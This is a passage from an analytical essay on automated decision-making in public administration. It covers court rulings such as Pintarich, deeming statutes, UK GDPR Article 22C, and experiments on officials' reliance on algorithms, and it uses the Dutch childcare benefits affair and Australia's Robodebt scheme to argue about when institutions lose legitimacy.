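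Two of the three judges accepted his reading of the letter but ruled against him. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had agreed to a payment date but had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he had no legal power to waive it.

Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that "the legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static" when agencies increasingly decide without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal work and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. If officials could disown a letter by pointing to what they had privately thought, nobody could rely on one. Kerr compared the case to an officer who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. The majority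 expected cases like this one to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because officials now work so closely with automated systems.

The dissent is more convincing about fairness, since Pintarich had no way to know what the officer was thinking. But the judgment is weaker authority against automated decisions than it first appears. The case involved a template that misreported what the officer thought, not a system that assessed the request. The majority also accepted that its general account of a decision might not suit every legal issue.

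If courts did apply the mental process test to a benefits agency, it could help or hurt claimants. A claimant could argue that nobody had decided to stop her payment if software had stopped it. But if software had approved another claimant's payment, she might find that nobody had decided to pay her, even if she had already spent the money. The test concerns only whether the agency exercised its authority, not how well it treated either claimant.

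Some German scholars similarly doubt that an automated output can be an administrative act, because no official has declared an intention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer answer that German law already treats an authority's silence past a deadline as granting some permits, so a statute can also treat a computer's output as a decision.

### Statutes that name an official as the decision-maker

Australian statutes often solve the problem this way. Kerr cited a 2011 law on business names under which a computer program's decisions count as those of a government agency. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal bills, says that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under legislation. The bill then normally provides that the system's decisions are "taken to be made" by a minister, a senior official or, in some cases, the agency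 itself.

A deeming provision treats a decision made by software as the decision of a named official, which settles who is legally responsible and gives people somebody to sue. It extends to software roughly what *Carltona* did for civil servants, whose acts count as the minister's own. But the official may know nothing about the case or the system. Although this legal fiction establishes authority for the decision, it cannot provide the consideration that the claimant was owed.

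The guidance warns agencies preparing legislation that Senate committees will ask whether a bill lets software make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether fixed criteria will replace judgement on the merits of each case. Its examples of such decisions include whether somebody is a fit and proper person and whether they have made reasonable efforts. An agency should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before it asks for a provision that lets software make such decisions, but the guidance does not forbid such a provision.

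In 2026 the Australian government proposed a bill that would allow automated decisions in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Australian Department of Health's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes automation of "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments. But according to a University of Technology Sydney commentary (UTS, 2026), the bill expressly covers decisions that involve discretion and evaluative judgement. It could therefore let software decide what support a disabled person needs. The university's Human Technology Institute (2026) also told a Senate inquiry that the bill contained hidden limits on review.

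The government added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. That gives people warning, but no way to stop the arrangement or to have an official consider their needs first. Parliament's approval would settle the agency's legal authority, but not whether a machine should decide how much help somebody needs to wash and dress.

Australia has no general statute on automated decision-making. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a private member's bill introduced in September, would create one. Existing Austrian law is stricter. According to a ministerial draft on the Austrian Parliament's website, it requires a person to approve each official decision, which is hard to reconcile with full automation.

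### When a person signs

Agencies can avoid many of these rules by having an official approve what the system recommends. Section 35a covers only decisions that software makes entirely by itself, and German law places few barriers in the way of software that advises. Britain draws a similar line. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains Article 22C of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law. Since 5 February 2026, it has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and rest solely on automated processing. People have a right to:

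- information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest the result.

These conditions govern procedure and do not give an agency authority to decide anything. They also do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Suppose two claimants each score 0.93. Software stops the first claimant's payment, and that claimant gets all four rights. A caseworker reads the second claimant's file for ten minutes, then follows the score and stops her payment. If ten minutes counts as meaningful involvement, she has only whatever protection other law gives her.

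One reason for the line is that someone whose case an official has properly considered has less need of a right to human intervention. But she may need information about the score just as much. The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in a case about Schufa, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score significantly determines whether a bank refuses a loan. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's objection that this makes protection less certain, because influence is harder to prove than the presence of a human being. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, discusses a transparency test that is also based on influence and covers programs "substantially and directly related" to making a decision.

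A signature therefore does more to establish authority than permissibility. If the official really did decide, it shows that the right person exercised the power, but it is little evidence that she had good grounds. The chair's typed name on the American humanities grant letters did not show even that the right person had exercised the power.

### What the official should have found out

Huq argues that English law already contains a rule about those grounds. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a newly elected council abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. The education secretary thought the council had too little time to select pupils, especially because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. But he had not established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers. Lord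 Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

Huq would apply this duty to the AI system as well as to the case. When AI materially influences a decision, the authority should inquire whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must inquire depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. An agency that stopped payments on a model's advice would need to find out far more than one that used a model to sort its mail.

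In the invented test of the benefits agency's model, 55 per cent of the flagged claims were proper. A caseworker who does not know that figure may read a flag as strong evidence of an improper payment, when the claim is more likely than not to be proper. She cannot learn the figure by reading the file carefully. The agency could meet much of the duty by testing the model once on its own claims and telling every caseworker the result, then repeating the test when the model or the claimants change.

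The duty is limited, however, because courts leave it mainly to the authority to decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. They do not intervene merely because further inquiries would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where important interests are at risk. Huq replies that the existing standard can adapt, because once officials rely substantially on a system, information about it becomes central to a rational decision. The courts have also held that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

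Huq proposes how courts should extend an old rule, and the proposal seems sound as far as it goes. Its practical weakness is that a claimant must first learn that a system influenced her case and then go to court. Article 22C does not guarantee that she will learn this if an official was meaningfully involved. Unless the agency disclosed the system, Craig's stricter standard would help somebody who has just lost her income little more than Huq's would.

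### How officials respond to advice

Whether a human reviewer is a real safeguard depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. Many lawyers worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments that tested for it. Participants made a simulated decision about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that should have made them cautious about that prediction.

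The first experiment had 605 participants and found no sign that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. A second, with 904, had the same result, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm either, and their responses showed no effect of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert.

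These results are evidence against the idea that officials defer more to computers than to human experts. They do not show that officials review advice well, because officials may defer too much to both. The civil servants were also deciding one imaginary case in a survey, without a queue of files or a supervisor who asked for explanations only when they disagreed with the system.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. This habit is reassuring when the officer is right and the system is wrong, but it also means that a prejudiced officer will accept advice that confirms her prejudice and reject advice that does not.

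The timing of automated advice also seems to matter. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (2024), participants judged whether defendants were guilty and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own view. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when it came first. The participants were not judges, but having caseworkers record a provisional view before they see the score seems a simple precaution.

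None of this supports a general rule that human review works or fails, but an agency can test what happens in its own offices. Suppose it randomly divides 1,000 flagged claims into two groups of 500. Caseworkers see the flag and score for the first group and decide the second from the file alone. If they stop 400 payments in the first group and 250 in the second, seeing the flag and score accounts for about 150 of the stoppages. With 55 per cent of flagged claims proper, only about 225 in each group would be improper, so at least 175 of the 400 stoppages would be mistakes. A court would learn more about whether the caseworkers were meaningfully involved from these figures than from their signatures on the 400 decisions.

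## How impermissible decisions can damage a legitimate institution

Serious enough faults in how an institution makes decisions seem to undermine its right to make them. Suppose the benefits agency tests its caseworkers and learns that at least 175 of the 400 payments they stopped were proper. It has wronged those claimants and owes them their money, but few people would conclude that it had lost the right to decide claims. If it had stopped 175,000 proper payments, ignored the tribunals that said so and hidden the figures from parliament, that conclusion would be much more tempting.

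### Three kinds of damage

The least an institution can lose is the binding force of a single decision. If the agency orders a claimant to repay £400 without real evidence that she was overpaid, she does not owe the money, though she may have to appeal to establish that. The agency can still look at her payslips and decide again.

An institution can also lose the moral right to make a whole class of decisions. An agency that has falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, for example, may lose the right to decide who committed fraud but keep the right to pay pensions. Parliament could recognise this loss by giving fraud cases to a court, but the agency may lose the moral right earlier, while the law still gives it the power to decide those cases.

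Finally, the public may stop believing in the institution, which damages only its perceived legitimacy. A false newspaper story could cause this even if the agency decides every claim well. But an agency may also send out worthless debt notices for years and keep the public's confidence, because hardly anyone except the recipients knows about them.

### The right to err and what uses it up

Adams's limited right to do wrong allows for the mistakes that any institution will make. Another reason for such a right is that people often disagree about whether a decision was mistaken, and they need somebody whose decision stands until an appeal settles the matter. The right does not excuse the mistake, and the person harmed can still demand a correction.

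How much error is tolerable depends partly on which alternatives are feasible. Purves and Davis (2022), in *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, quote an example from Adams's later work. A mid-nineteenth-century hospital with no effective cancer treatment could be legitimate, but a hospital with the same equipment would be illegitimate today because much better ones are feasible. Likewise, an agency has less excuse for mistakes that a telephone call to the claimant would have prevented.

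Whether an institution keeps its right to err plausibly depends partly on the scale and persistence of its mistakes. Scale is relative to the number of decisions the institution makes. Two hundred wrongful stoppages among ten million payments suggest ordinary human error, while 200 among 250 suggest that the procedure does not work. Persistence matters because the usual excuse for a mistake is that nobody knew about it. Officials lose that excuse if they keep using a method they know gives wrong results, and those results become part of their policy.

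Preventing the correction of mistakes is worse than making them, because it removes one of the reasons for the agency's right to decide. Claimants can reasonably put up with a mistaken decision for a while if an appeal will correct it, but not if they can't appeal or the agency ignores the outcome. Concealment prevents everyone else from stepping in. It is especially damaging on a democratic theory of authority, because an agency that gets its authority from parliament can hardly claim to be carrying out parliament's wishes while misleading parliament about what it is doing.

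The number of people harmed can therefore be a misleading measure of damage to an institution's legitimacy. Suppose a software fault stops 100,000 payments on a Monday, and the agency announces the fault on Tuesday and pays everyone by Friday. Another agency wrongly stops 500 payments a year for ten years and loses the appeal letters on purpose. The second agency has done more to forfeit its right to decide, even though the first stopped twenty times as many payments.

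### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents on modest incomes can claim a benefit towards the cost of daycare. Cofone reports in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that, for most of the 2010s, the tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in these claims. Frost criticises this model, in which a high score stopped a family's payments at once and dual nationality raised the score. Cofone reports that the authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

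The model was only part of the cause. The tax authority and the courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. A family that received €10,000 and lacked a receipt for €200 could owe all €10,000. This rule applied no matter how a family had come to the authority's attention, so a fairer model would have changed which families were harmed but not how much each had to repay.

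The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until October 2019, which left parents with little chance of winning an appeal. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee of inquiry concluded that basic principles of the rule of law had suffered, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and tax officials. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but he also led the next government.

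The resignation shows that ministers accepted political responsibility, but it does not settle whether the tax authority had lost its entitlement to decide. That question is harder than the case's notoriety suggests, because the authority could argue that it had applied the law as the courts understood it. This partly excuses the officials, but it made matters worse for the families, since the courts that should have corrected the mistake were making it too.

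A better argument does not depend on the number of families. On Christiano's theory, a democracy has authority because it visibly treats people as equals. Counting dual nationality as a sign of fraud treats some citizens as more suspect than others for no good reason, and a statute could not have made that acceptable. On this view, the authority never had a claim to select people for suspicion in this way. Its claim to judge childcare fraud by other methods would have weakened gradually as false accusations accumulated over the years.

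### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with trials in 2015, compared two databases and used simple division, with no machine learning. Former judge Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which heard 115 witnesses. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the scheme worked and why it lasted so long.

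The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, had for years compared recipients' declared income with tax records and treated a discrepancy as a reason to look further. Each year, officials picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for exact figures. Under Robodebt, the government planned to act on some 867,000 discrepancies from three financial years, with as little human involvement as possible. The budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

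The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If a recipient confirmed that total, or did not explain why it differed from the income they had declared, the system divided the total evenly across the period the employer had reported. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and spend 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly declaring no income. If her employer reported the job as lasting the whole year, the system would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights and count A$500 as her income in each.

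Suppose recipients could earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit was reduced, and lost 50 cents of it for every dollar above that. The student would appear to have been overpaid A$175 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. She would get a bill for A$2,275, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty, although she owed nothing.

She could clear herself only by producing evidence from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of recipients had made contact, so officials could expect the system to average most people's income. By late January 2017 it had averaged the incomes of 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online version.

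Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later said that no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the department assessed income would not change.

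Tribunal members repeatedly set debts aside because averaged income could not prove what somebody had earned. The department corrected those individual cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018, an outside law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, and officials never asked for a final version. The government conceded only in November 2019, when the Federal Court declared, in a recipient's case, that averaged income could not establish a debt.

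The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. A statement by the Australian Prime Minister's office, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which presumably includes people who had not yet paid. The scheme also failed financially. By September 2019 it had cost A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, little more than the government later had to refund.

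Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and referred several people for investigation. In March 2026, Australia's anti-corruption commission found that two former public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared four others, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister.

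### What the department lost

Robodebt used up the department's right to err in all four ways. The debts had no binding force, and the department could not lose the power to raise debts by averaging because it never had it. But it could lose its claim to pursue old overpayments by lawful means, and by 2018 there was a strong case that it had, since it was disregarding the tribunal that was supposed to correct it. That case does not extend to its entitlement to pay benefits, because no other body could have taken over quickly, and stopping the payments would have harmed the people the scheme had already wronged.

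Responsibility extends beyond the few people who ran the scheme, because new officials under the same arrangements could have done the same thing. Replacing dishonest officials would therefore not be enough to restore the department's standing. According to the commission's overview, the ombudsman, the tribunal, the privacy regulator and the office that coordinates government legal work all failed to hinder the scheme. The commission recommended changing these arrangements, for example by publishing tribunal rulings that raise important points of law. It also proposed a clear route to review automated decisions, independent scrutiny of the rules behind them, and a body with the power to audit them.

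Robodebt also helps show which features of automation cause harm, because its calculation was simple enough for anyone to follow. The debt notices gave no explanation, and officials had removed the step at which a person would have asked what the recipient really earned. These problems did not depend on a complex model, so an agency cannot remove the risks by promising to use only simple, fixed rules. A machine learning system could have caused the same harm and been harder to expose, since critics of Robodebt could work out the error on paper.

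### Trustworthiness as a condition of legitimacy

Purves and Davis connect such failures to an institution's entitlement. They begin with the case of Eric Loomis. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge sentenced him to six years in prison after consulting a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Loomis could not examine how the program worked because its method was a trade secret. The state's supreme court upheld his sentence.

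On their account, an institution is fully trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

1. It is competent at what people depend on it to do.
2. It responds to their dependence by design, and not by luck.
3. It gives them adequate reason to believe that it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition concerns an institution's rules and incentives more than the motives of its staff. Up to 70 Los Angeles police officers were implicated in a corruption scandal that included the theft of cocaine from evidence lockers. An internal inquiry blamed weak supervision. Purves and Davis argue that a department with such weak supervision would have been untrustworthy even if no officer had taken advantage of it.

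Opaque algorithms threaten all three conditions. Officials who follow a system they cannot understand may lose expertise. One police captain said a program for predicting crime "involves a mathematical equation I know nothing about". A police force that cannot explain how its system selects neighbourhoods for patrols cannot show residents that the system is free of hidden racial discrimination. Residents then have less reason to trust the police, even if the system does not discriminate.

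An institution's trustworthiness affects its legitimacy in two ways, the first of which is by affecting whether people perceive it as legitimate. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that people who regard legal authorities as legitimate are more likely to report obeying the law and asking those authorities for help. When trust falls, fewer witnesses come forward and the police solve fewer crimes, which reduces trust further.

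The second kind of damage is to the institution's entitlement to power. Purves and Davis argue that each theory of legitimacy requires trustworthiness, without choosing between them. For example, nobody would rationally agree to give power to a state that was incompetent or indifferent to their needs. And if an institution's entitlement depends on doing better than the feasible alternatives, a police force that witnesses avoid has a weaker claim than one they help.

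This last argument implies that an institution can deserve trust and still lose legitimacy because people do not trust it, an uncomfortable consequence that Purves and Davis accept. A hostile campaign could then take away part of a good police force's right to act. Purves and Davis could reply that distrust counts only when it makes the force worse at its job, which is a fair limit. The argument is also stronger for the police, who depend on witnesses, than for a tax office that receives wage records automatically.

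Their view is that impermissible decisions gradually weaken an institution's legitimacy, which does not imply that a single opaque tool makes it illegitimate. A police force with a good record could presumably remain legitimate after buying one such tool. Algorithms can also make an institution more trustworthy. Researchers working with the police in Charlotte, North Carolina, built a model to predict which officers were at risk of an adverse incident, so that the department could intervene early.

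### Experiments on what people believe

Recent experiments measure how automation affects the public's beliefs about government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail. Some described human officials, and others described AI that made routine work quicker or better. A third set added the risk that the state would become dependent on AI, that nobody could properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

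Reading only about the benefits of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel less in control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about a risk increased the feeling of lost control much more, to an average of between 5.36 and 5.43, compared with 4.14 among people who read about human officials. People who read about a risk also trusted government less than those who read about human officials. Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which people support AI because of its early gains and discover the drawbacks later.

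The effects are smaller when AI advises and people decide. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version an AI system proposed the sites, and in the other a citizens' council did. A public authority made the final choice in both. People thought the citizens' council gave the public slightly more say, but the researchers detected no difference in how fair people found the process or how good they thought the result was. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of AI, because citizens met and deliberated in only one version.

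Officials and citizens seem to want similar protections. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports experiments on child protection with 842 senior Finnish administrators and 3,245 citizens. Transparency and human discretion made automated decisions seem more legitimate to both groups, and the effects were larger among administrators. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) summarises an earlier German experiment in which people consistently regarded fully automated political decisions as illegitimate.

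None of this shows whether an institution is entitled to decide. The British experiment randomly assigned people to read different descriptions, but the government was the same in every case. If entitlement depended on belief, that government would have had more right to tax people who happened to read about AI's benefits than people who happened to read about its risks. A survey also gives everyone's answer equal weight, although most respondents may never claim the benefit in question. And people can only judge what they know about, so Australians who believed their ministers in 2017 would have thought Robodebt was lawful.

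An agency that has earned its authority by other means can still use the experiments to judge which arrangements will make people willing to cooperate with it. If distrust makes an institution less effective, the experiments are also indirect evidence about whether it is entitled to its authority, according to theories that make that entitlement depend on performance.

### How trust and usefulness can mislead

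People rely on institutions they trust partly to avoid checking everything themselves, so a trusted body can protect a bad system. When Australia's ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017, the Department of Social Services first gave it a new legal opinion supporting averaging, but not the 2014 advice against it. The ombudsman eventually obtained the earlier advice, along with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered, and decided not to question the scheme's legality. The published report, to which the Department of Human Services had contributed heavily, concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law.

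Ministers then cited the ombudsman's report in reply to criticism from journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee. According to the overview of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, they treated the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The ombudsman's independence made the reassurance convincing, so public trust in the ombudsman delayed the correction of the department responsible for the scheme. The commission recommended that departments be legally required to help with the ombudsman's investigations, and that all communications with a department under investigation be logged. The log would let outsiders see how much of a reassuring report came from the department itself.

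An agency may also be able to protect its reputation by buying a system from a company, even though it would be just as responsible for using that system as for using one it built itself. In a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* found that respondents held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by people, but assigned more responsibility to bodies that had developed the algorithm themselves than to bodies that had used an outside firm's.

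A system's apparent objectivity can also make its users' decisions seem objective. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges, who faced heavy caseloads and public scrutiny, cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who mentions the score only when it is high seems to be following the evidence but remains free to ignore it. The judges already had the authority to decide, so the scores affected only how well founded their decisions seemed. The article adds that errors in the scores may eventually erode confidence in the judges too.

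The same effect is more dangerous when a body has no authority. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". People may come to see a junta as a legitimate government if its software pays every pension on time. In the British experiment, people who read only about AI's practical benefits trusted the government more, which suggests how this could happen, though the effect might be different under a junta.

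People can also come to depend on a junta that is useful to them. If the junta dismisses the officials who used to calculate pensions, soon nobody else will be able to pay those pensions, and it can argue that it has to stay in charge. But it made itself necessary by removing the people who could have done the work instead, and that cannot give it a right to the power it seized.
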